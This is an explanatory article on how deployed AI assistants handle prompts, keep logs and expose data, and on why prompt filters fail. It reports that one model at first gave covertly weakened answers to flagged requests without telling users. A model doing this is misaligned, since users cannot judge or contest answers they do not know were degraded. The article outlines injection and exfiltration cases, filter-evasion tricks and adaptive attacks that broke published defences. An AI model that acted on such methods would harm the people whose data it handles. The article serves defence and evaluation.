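# Prompt filtering, data retention and information exposure in deployed AI systems

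## What happens to a prompt in a deployed AI system?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a sequence. Companies usually build the model into an assistant, chatbot or search tool, where other software collects documents for it, screens its inputs and outputs, carries out actions and keeps records. The model and this software together make up a deployed AI system. Such a system can expose sensitive information in three connected ways: its filters may let through text they should stop, the model may have access to information the user shouldn't see, and the companies running the system may store or share more than they need.

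Filtering, retention and exposure all concern the prompt. In this field, a prompt is all the text a model receives for one request, and the user's typed question is often the smallest part of it. The prompt also includes the instructions of the operator (the company that deploys the assistant) and any documents the software adds.

### One request, from question to answer

A hypothetical firm of 2,000 people has an AI assistant that can read mail, files and calendars. Each person sends it 20 prompts a day, which comes to 40,000 a day and ten million over a year of 250 working days. In one of these prompts, a purchasing manager asks what contract changes the firm's packaging supplier has requested and when she next meets them.

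The model's training data contained none of the firm's mail, so the software first searches a store of documents and adds the matches to the prompt, a step called retrieval. Suppose it finds four emails from the supplier and a draft of the contract. Before adding anything, it checks permissions, the rules for who may open which item. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar commercial assistant, follows this order. According to Microsoft's description of its architecture, the software searches the mail, chats and documents that the signed-in employee has permission to open, adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the result to the model and returns the answer to the app.

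The software then assembles the prompt from the operator's standing instructions (answer briefly, cite the sources), the question, the excerpts and a list of actions the assistant can take. A prompt filter inspects text before it reaches the model and can block, alter or reroute it. Filters range from simple word lists to separate language models. For this request, which text the filter covers matters as much as the type of filter, because a firm that screens only the typed question leaves four emails from outside the company unscreened.

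The prompt now goes to the model, which for most firms runs on an outside company's machines. This company is called the inference provider. The model finds the contract changes in the emails but no meeting date. It cannot open a calendar itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the calendar search and the supplier. The software runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model for another round. Developers use the term "agent" for an assistant that plans and acts in such rounds. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, warn that each round is a new opportunity for faulty reasoning or for malicious data to take over the plan.

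Finally, the output filter inspects the model's answer before the software delivers it or acts on it. The app then displays the answer. This step carries some risk because an app may automatically fetch an image from a web address that the model wrote, and that address can contain data.

### One stream of text

The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that it handles as numbers. OpenAI's published message format for gpt-oss, its family of openly available models, includes a worked example. The operator asks for a friendly tone and lists some weather functions, and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The software combines these into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends and a label giving its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The model produces a request for the weather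 function and then a token that halts it. The software calls the function, adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as another labelled message, and feeds the longer sequence back to the model, together with the model's own earlier reasoning.

OpenAI ranks these roles from system messages at the top to tool results at the bottom, and the model should follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. Training makes the model tend to do this, but the format doesn't enforce it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer a text's role more from how it is written than from its label.

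Prompt injection resembles an older attack on SQL, the language in which programs query databases. If a program pasted a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor could type something that the database would run as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the programmer set the query's structure first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because language models have no equivalent fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, while a model processes both by predicting the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell code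 from data and which natural language lacks.

It is unclear whether the defect is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without any enforced separation. The proof leaves open whether a model built differently could avoid the defect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists some candidate designs, including prompts with typed regions and attention mechanisms that track where each passage came from, though the labels in such a design would have to change what the model does, not just mark the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is more doubtful, describing most current methods as best-effort heuristics and treating it as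 an open question whether separation is attainable.

The dispute makes little difference for products already in use. Google marks web content as untrusted for the Gemini model in its Chrome browser and trains the model on known attacks, but still describes the model as "inherently vulnerable" to instructions hidden in web pages.

A model also has no built-in way to track who may see what, because its prompt is a flat stream of text. A file server attaches permissions to a file and checks them whenever somebody opens it. When software copies a paragraph from that file into a prompt, it doesn't copy the permissions. The model then can't tell a paragraph that the whole firm may read from one meant only for three directors, unless somebody adds a note, and the note is just more text in the stream. Dependable access control therefore has to happen before the text enters the prompt.

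Copilot checks permissions at that point, but the check depends on those permissions being set correctly. Microsoft tells customers that they are responsible for giving the right people access to the right content. If a colleague once shared a salary spreadsheet with the entire company by mistake, the purchasing manager has permission to open it, and retrieval can put it in her prompt even though she never knew it existed. Security staff use the term "oversharing" for access permissions that are wider than anyone intended. The operator's instructions are also exposed. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) notes that they share a trust boundary with the user's input, which often makes them easy for a user to extract, and he advises developers to keep sensitive data out of them.

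### Injection, jailbreak and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, and Simon Willison, a software developer, named it that September. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect when the assistant reads it in a document, email or web page on somebody else's behalf. David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the tool hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

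The indirect form is the bigger worry for the firm in the example, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can place text where the model will read it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists assistants with access to email, files and calendars among the systems at risk, and the purchasing manager's assistant has access to all three.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid, such as instructions for building a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaks with indirect prompt injections, which use some of the same techniques, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim rather than the attacker and may not notice it.

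Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. An injection can cause it, and so can an employee who is careless with a memory stick.

### The copies left behind

By the time the purchasing manager has read her answer and closed the window, the text of her request can exist in eight kinds of places besides the original mailbox and files.

| Place | What it can hold after her question | Who usually controls it |
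|---|---|---|
| Application logs | The question, the excerpts, the tool calls and the answer | The firm, or the vendor of the assistant |
| Provider logs | The full prompt and answer, with the verdicts of automated checks | The inference provider |
| Caches | Intermediate calculations that save work when a later prompt starts with the same text | The inference provider |
| Backups | Earlier states of any other store in this list | Whoever runs that store |
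| Chat history | The question, the answer and references to the sources | The employee, within the firm's rules |
| Assistant memory | Facts noted for later, such as the supplier's name | The employee or the vendor |
| Search indexes | Pieces of the mail and files in a form suited to searching | The firm or the provider |
| Data set aside for training | Prompts and answers chosen to improve a model | The provider or the firm |

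Retention means keeping these copies, and the retention period is the time before they are deleted. Each place can have its own period, and deleting a copy in one place does not necessarily delete the others. According to Microsoft, an employee who uses Copilot can delete her chat history, but her firm can set a policy that keeps a copy of deleted conversations for legal searches. Where a retention label applies automatically, the system also preserves the exact version of each file that an answer linked to, even if somebody later edits or deletes the original. A question about a contract can therefore leave a preserved copy of the contract. Copilot also saves files that she uploads to the chat in a separate folder in her cloud storage.

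OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Abuse-monitoring logs, which it creates by default, may contain prompts, answers and the outputs of classifiers that check for misuse. Application state is the data a feature needs to keep to work, such as a stored conversation or a set of documents prepared for search. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. It also notes that data sent to outside tool servers falls under those servers' own retention policies, so an assistant that calls a third party's tool creates another copy that neither the company running the assistant nor the model provider can delete.

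Good security practice also increases the amount of data stored. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Díaz and colleagues want records of inputs, tool calls and, ideally, intermediate reasoning. Without such a log, the firm could hardly reconstruct what an attacker took. But full logging also copies everything the system retrieves, so Díaz and colleagues insist on protecting the sensitive data in the logs too. If the software adds five excerpts to each prompt, the example firm writes 200,000 excerpts of its own mail and files into a log every day.

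### How the three weaknesses combine

Now suppose a stranger sends the purchasing manager an email about packaging prices that includes a passage meant for the assistant. She never opens it. A week later she asks her question about the contract, and the system retrieves the stranger's email along with the supplier's because it matches the subject. The prompt filter fails to detect the passage and lets it through. The model treats the passage as an instruction and issues a tool call for other messages, such as ones containing bank details.

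The permission check does not stop this, because the search runs in the manager's name and she may open every item in her mailbox. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a component uses its privileges for someone who has none. David C thinks that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that designers should work on limiting the damage. Here the damage can extend to the whole mailbox and, if the firm has an oversharing problem, to the salary spreadsheet.

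Rehberger reports that in February 2024 a researcher found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker's email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Clicking the link would have sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and attributes this sort of spread to weak isolation between the layers of an agent. About 66% of the papers deal with what enters the model, including injections and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% deal with the actions that follow, such as misuse of tools.

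Suppose, finally, that the firm's output filter happens to block the answer, so no data reaches the stranger. The application log still holds the malicious email and every message the assistant read because of it. The provider's log may hold the same text, since each search result went back to the model as part of a new prompt. Technicians with access to the application log can read mail they had no permission to open in the mailbox. Even if the manager deletes the stranger's email and her own messages that afternoon, the logged copies will stay until their retention periods run out.

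## How do prompt filters work, and what do their error rates mean?

A prompt filter can block hostile or forbidden requests, such as a passage hidden in a stranger's email or a user's demand for malware, because of what they could make the model do. It can also stop employees from sending sensitive data, such as a customer list, to an outside model. The harm in that case is that another company now holds a copy of the data, regardless of how the model responds.

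The risk of outgoing data drew wide attention in spring 2023, when engineers in Samsung's semiconductor business pasted company source code into ChatGPT to get help with errors. The code went to OpenAI's servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned such tools on company devices. A filter built to catch prompt injection would have passed those prompts, because there was no attacker and the engineers were making ordinary requests for help with code.

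### How a filter reaches a decision

The simplest filters compare text with a list of keywords and patterns. A keyword rule looks for a fixed phrase, and a pattern rule allows some variation, such as any of several verbs followed by any of several nouns. The software adds up the severity of the matching rules and flags the text if the total is high enough. These rules run fast and rarely err on wording they cover, but they miss the same instruction when it is reworded or translated. Munirathinam (2026), who develops the open-source filter prompt-shield, describes this weakness from experience with it in *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

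Developers train a classifier by collecting texts labelled hostile or harmless and adjusting a small language model until its scores fit the labels. The classifier can then score texts it has never seen. One version of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has only 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so running it on every prompt takes little computing power. Classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but they also learn which words tend to accompany attacks, so they may flag an employee's question about what prompt injection is.

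Some operators use a second, general-purpose language model as a judge. The software gives it the prompt and a written policy and asks whether the prompt violates the policy. A judge can use context that a small classifier misses, but it needs more computing and takes longer. It also has to read the prompt, and a hostile prompt may contain instructions aimed at the judge.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combines the two approaches. Its engineers write a set of rules about allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution, generate training examples from it, and train a language model on them to act as a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the classifier scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer as the main model writes it. Reading both together helps when the answer looks innocent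 by itself, for instance because the model has replaced chemical names with food names.

Cunningham and colleagues also use probes, detectors that read the main model's internal activity. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

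Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. During training the probe averages its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not cause a whole answer to be flagged. The main model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The drawback for most firms is that only the company running the model can read its activations, so a customer of a closed model cannot add a probe.

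Scanners can find credentials and personal data more easily when the data has a known form. Many online services issue access keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a pattern rule can match them with few errors. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which a scanner can recompute to discard nine out of ten random digit strings. To find passwords and keys without a fixed prefix, the scanner measures how random a string looks. Names and addresses have no fixed form, so the scanner needs a trained classifier that labels words by their role in the sentence.

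Source code and draft contracts are even harder to detect. A scanner can compute fingerprints, which are short codes derived from overlapping pieces of text, and compare them with the fingerprints of files that the firm has marked confidential. This catches a pasted copy but not a summary of it. A rule against all source code would also have stopped the Samsung engineers, but it would block every programmer who wanted help with harmless code.

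### What an alarm is worth

Most of these filters give each prompt a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of hostile prompts that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that do. Precision is the share of alarms set off by hostile prompts. It matters most to whoever has to deal with the alarms, and it depends heavily on how common hostile prompts are.

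Take a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 prompts are hostile. The filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999. Of 10,094 alarms, then, 95 are real, a precision of 0.94%. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and π for the share of prompts that are hostile, the general formula is:

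precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

When hostile prompts are this rare, a better detection rate barely improves precision. A filter that caught all 100 hostile prompts would still have a precision of 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

In the example firm, with 40,000 prompts a day and the same share of hostile ones, this filter would raise about 400 false alarms a day and catch roughly four attacks. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, staff will need 33 hours a day to check the false ones. Screening retrieved documents produces more false alarms. Suppose a prompt consists of a question and five excerpts, and the filter scores each piece separately with the same 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, 5.9% of harmless prompts will contain at least one flagged piece, or more than 2,300 a day.

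Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The second row of the table below shows the filter just described, and the rates in the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
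| High | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 28.6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low catches 25 more attacks and causes 8,999 more false alarms, or 360 for each extra attack. The next step down adds 9,999 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with a false alarm. A precision under 1% can be acceptable for a filter against biological weapons, but it would be unreasonable for one against bad language.

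A second check eases the trade-off. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe with a low threshold screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. Because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, the system can tolerate many of them. The pair also works better than either part alone because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system used about a fortieth of the computation their single large classifier needed.

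### After the alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Blocking the prompt is the safest response but also the most annoying, since the employee gets no answer and may turn to an unapproved tool on her phone. Cleaning the prompt works well for personal data, because the scanner can replace a card number with a placeholder and send the rest. But the model will give a worse answer if it needs the missing detail, and it is hard to know how much to cut from a hostile document.

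The system can also ask the user to confirm, which lets the employee use her own judgement about her data. But if 99 warnings in 100 are false, she will soon confirm without reading. A warning is also useless against an injection if it doesn't show her the hidden passage. Finally, the software can send the request to another model, such as one on the firm's own machines for confidential data, or one less capable of doing harm for dangerous requests.

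### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose rerouting for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, but has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cyber filter uses the two stages described above, in which a probe checks all traffic and a trained language model checks whatever the probe flags. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. The API returns a refusal with a reason by default, but developers can opt into rerouting.

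At first, when Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Critics attacked this within hours of the release (Fortune, 2026). Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe visible rerouting for this category, as it did for the others. False positives are especially harmful when the weakening is hidden, because users who don't know their request was flagged can't report the mistake or give the answer less weight.

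Anthropic deliberately set these filters to over-block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but still trigger the classifiers, and says this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The argument is that a user who gets slightly past the boundary will reach only the harmless material in the margin. The margin also lets a company release a model before its classifier is precise.

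At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For 2,000 employees with one session a day each, that would mean fewer than 100 interrupted sessions a day. But the rate varies widely by task. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at first, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so those testers could not measure Fable 5 on it at all.

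Two later changes show the difference between making a filter stricter and making it more accurate. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it on new data produced from them, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. It is hard to tell how far the August retraining achieved this, because Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous content but gives no detection rate.

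Besides the user's question, the filters check memory, files, web results and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1. If the purchasing manager's packaging supplier attached a toxicology report to an email, the filters could send her question about contract dates to another model. Biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until she changes it back, and the same email may then trigger the filter again.

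Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose another model. Some false alarms also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those in biology. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, and it limits the charge to the categories where it says false positives are rarest. Anthropic no longer limits rerouting to Fable. It now also reroutes cyber requests on Opus 5 and 5.5, which may also go to Opus 4.8.

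The system card reports that the cyber filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to build a working exploit for a known flaw in a browser engine. That is a 99.3% detection rate on tasks whose purpose is obvious. But the filter took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, and the rate doesn't show how much of the work the model had done by then.

### Measured rates and their limits

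Published figures for over-blocking differ widely, partly because evaluators count different things. Sharma and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that Anthropic's earlier filters caused 19 more refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They present this as a large improvement on 0.38%, but that earlier figure counts conversations, not queries. Their version of the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement over that version is modest.

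The 0.05% of prompts flagged includes any genuine attacks, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, which is very low. But if 100 prompts in a million were hostile and the filter caught all of them, 400 of its 500 alarms would still be false.

Filters that a firm could install itself have done worse in published tests. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks the user's input with pattern rules and a classifier, ranks sources inside the prompt, and then checks the answer. On 5,080 samples and three models, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds. Its false-positive rate was 4.8%, which would mean about 1,900 false alarms a day at the example firm.

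Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's pattern rules on three public collections of attacks that had not been used to design the rules. The rules detected 64.0% of the attacks in one collection, 55.2% in another and 85.2% in the third. The type of attack explains much of the difference. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections without such wording, which is the relevant figure for an assistant that reads incoming mail.

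The length of an attack also matters. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested five lightweight defences on ten small open models. The defences stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got through. This weakness would not have shown up in a test set of one-line attacks.

All these collections are fixed test sets, so every filter is tested on the same prompts. This makes them useful for comparing filters, but small sets can't reveal low error rates. Munirathinam added a detector that compares a prompt with known attacks while allowing for synonyms, and it caused no new false positives on 56 harmless samples. Zero errors in 56 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. On a larger set of 339 harmless prompts with vocabulary typical of attacks, adding the detector raised the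 false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. That set is deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary office mail may be lower, but the firm could only find out by testing the detector on its own traffic.

A filter's test results are also misleadingly good when the test resembles its training data. Another of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for sudden changes of writing style, scored perfectly on a synthetic benchmark released with the tool. In a set of 50 newly generated business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained hidden instructions. Several detectors together caught 22 of the 30.

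Precision measured on a test set can also mislead, because it depends on the share of prompts that are hostile. If half are hostile, the filter with 95% detection and 1% false positives has a precision of 99%, compared with under 1% in the base-rate example. A buyer who reads only the precision figure would learn almost nothing about the alarms to expect in deployment.

The attacks in a fixed test set don't change in response to the filter. In a small trial, Munirathinam's synonym-matching detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none of them after an adaptive attacker who knew its scoring table reworded them.

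## Why do prompt filters fail against people who adapt to them?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and revises the attack according to how that defence responds. The attacker who defeated Munirathinam's synonym-matching detector had its scoring table. Few attackers know a filter that well, but they often don't need to, because most filters share the same few weaknesses.

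### What filters miss

A filter and the model behind it can interpret the same text differently. The filter has to check every prompt quickly, so it is usually much smaller than the model and may not understand a rare language or a riddle that the model can work out. It may also be given less of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found this problem in Anthropic's older design, in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer without the prompt. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. Others had the model replace chemical names with food names. The newer design, which scores the answer together with the prompt, makes both tricks harder.

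Classifiers learn from attacks that people have already used. They do well on new examples of the same kinds, but an attacker can try something else. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has learned its examples too closely is still somewhat useful, because many later inputs resemble the earlier ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that security can't rely on that resemblance, because real attacks will inevitably differ from the examples.

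A user can spread a harmful request over several messages. Each may be a question that a student or a nurse could ask, and the purpose is clear only from the whole series. A filter that scores one message at a time cannot detect it. Scoring the whole conversation after every message would help, but in a conversation of 20 equally long messages the filter would process 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20. Caching avoids most of that repetition. Even then, the user can continue in a new conversation or from another account, so that no conversation contains the whole series.

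Hostile instructions inside documents are also hard to detect because they can be worded exactly like legitimate ones. A supplier may have good reason to ask a purchasing manager to send a signed contract to a new address, and a fraudster can make the same request. Only the owner of the address differs, and the text doesn't show who that is. Many of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues collected showed no obvious harm or intention to override the user, so the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless documents. Commercial filters have the same difficulty. EchoLeak, an email attack on Copilot, got past Microsoft's filter.

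Credential scanners look for known prefixes and random-looking strings, but many secrets have neither. A password of four words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 has about 52 bits of randomness (each bit doubles the number of possibilities), so it is harder to guess than eight random letters and digits, which have about 48. But the words look like ordinary English, and a scanner that measures how random the characters are will probably pass them. The price in a sealed bid is even harder to recognise, because only its purpose makes it secret. A stricter scanner would start to flag harmless text such as order numbers and file names.

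Employees also adapt to scanners, often without meaning harm. If the scanner blocks a configuration file, an engineer with a deadline may retype the part she needs help with or send a screenshot.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues attacked them in a loop, proposing text, scoring the system's response and revising the most promising attempts.

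For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. In the search method, a language model rewrote the best attempts so far, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacking model made five attempts per session, and training made its more successful attempts more likely. A third method calculates promising changes from the target model's internals. The researchers used it on only one defence and consider such methods unreliable for language models. More than 500 people also entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

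| Approach | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, repeating the user's request or adding an optimised safety instruction | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tried for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
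| Checking text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Running a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

These figures show how little the earlier tests had revealed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains injections. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. The figures can't be used to rank the four approaches, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences.

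The figures below compare the filters on AgentDojo, with each one placed in front of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
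| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard would have looked perfect in a test that used only the fixed attack, but it stopped the assistant from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard barely affected the assistant's usefulness but rarely stopped the fixed attack. The median query counts somewhat understate the effort needed to find a working attack, because they exclude scenarios in which the search failed.

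The choice of model also matters. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any filter, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these figures but did not test this.

People did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the contestants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

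The automated attackers may have had unrealistic advantages, since they had ample computing power and, in the filter tests, received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails the purchasing manager gets no such score, but several of these filters are public, so he can run a copy and practise on it. The contestants didn't know that the assistants might have defences, though they could watch the assistants' reasoning and actions. In an earlier test, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

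Combining filters helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. Munirathinam found that 20 short attacks designed to avoid his writing-style detector all got past it, but his full set of detectors caught every one. The attacker hadn't adapted to the full set, though. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working against several safeguards combined.

They argue from these results against relying on fixed test sets, which are small and contain attacks that date from older models. Developers also often train their defences on similar examples. They found that defences that stopped nearly all attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack. In image recognition, too, researchers had repeatedly broken published defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

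Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Researchers can only try hard to break it and fail, so a good result is stronger evidence the harder they tried. A buyer therefore needs to know who attacked the filter, for how long and with what knowledge of it. A fixed set of known attacks is still useful as an easy first check, because a filter that misses old attacks, as Model Armor did here, is unlikely to stop new ones.

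### Usefulness against robustness

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptive attacker and measures how much each defence impairs ordinary use. It trains a small language model to write injections, using only the defended system's answers as feedback. Against a strong defence, almost every early attempt fails, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to copy the few successes and stop exploring. PISmith encourages variety while successes are rare and gives each one extra weight. These changes raised the success rate of a single attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, from 5% to 87%. Training took 100 examples and 15,000 queries, and the resulting attacker also worked on 12 sets of tasks it had not trained on.

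Yin and colleagues then tested seven other defences on a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and none stopped the attacks while keeping the model fully useful. With no defence, the model scored 74% on ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it, and a single PISmith injection succeeded 92% of the time. PromptArmor, which uses another model to remove suspicious passages, changed neither figure. DataSentinel cut the attack success rate to 52% but also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks to 55%.

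Some of the robustness comes simply from blocking documents. On a task of finding the right passage in a long text, DataSentinel reduced attack success to 2% but also cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 8%. Removing a document stops any injection it contains, but also prevents the user from getting an answer from it.

Some defences reduce a model's usefulness more than others and also stop fewer attacks, so a firm that accepts a less useful model doesn't necessarily get much protection. PIGuard left the model with a usefulness score of 72% and cut attack success to 82%. PromptGuard left it with a score of 66%, and 89% of attacks succeeded. DataFilter also did better than DataSentinel on both measures, with a usefulness score of 63% and an attack success rate of 49%.

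The loss also depends on the task. With PIGuard, it was two percentage points here and 35 in Nasr and colleagues' test, which used a different model and office tasks.

The model in this comparison was an easy target, since it followed even plainly worded injections 63% of the time. Many of the injected tasks were also simple, such as adding an advertisement to the answer or showing a false error message. AgentDojo is harder for an attacker because the assistant has to pick the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient's address. Single PISmith attempts against GPT-5-nano succeeded 24% of the time there, and training the attacker on more varied examples raised this to 52%.

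### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 299. In one of Nasr and colleagues' contest challenges, a similar share of submissions, 1.1%, succeeded against a version of GPT-5 protected by MELON.

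The formula also shows why a large reduction in the success rate per try can achieve little. If a filter cuts that rate from 10% to 1%, its vendor can truthfully claim that it stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. But an attacker who makes 100 tries still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, down from nearly 100% without the filter, and after 1,000 tries the chance is nearly 100% again.

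Repeated attempts to get past a filter may not be independent. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, sending that text again gains the attacker nothing. Some targets are also much harder than others. PISmith succeeded in 24% of attempts against GPT-5-nano. If those attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 94%, but Yin and colleagues measured 38%. Most attempts probably succeeded in some scenarios and almost none in others, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieved little.

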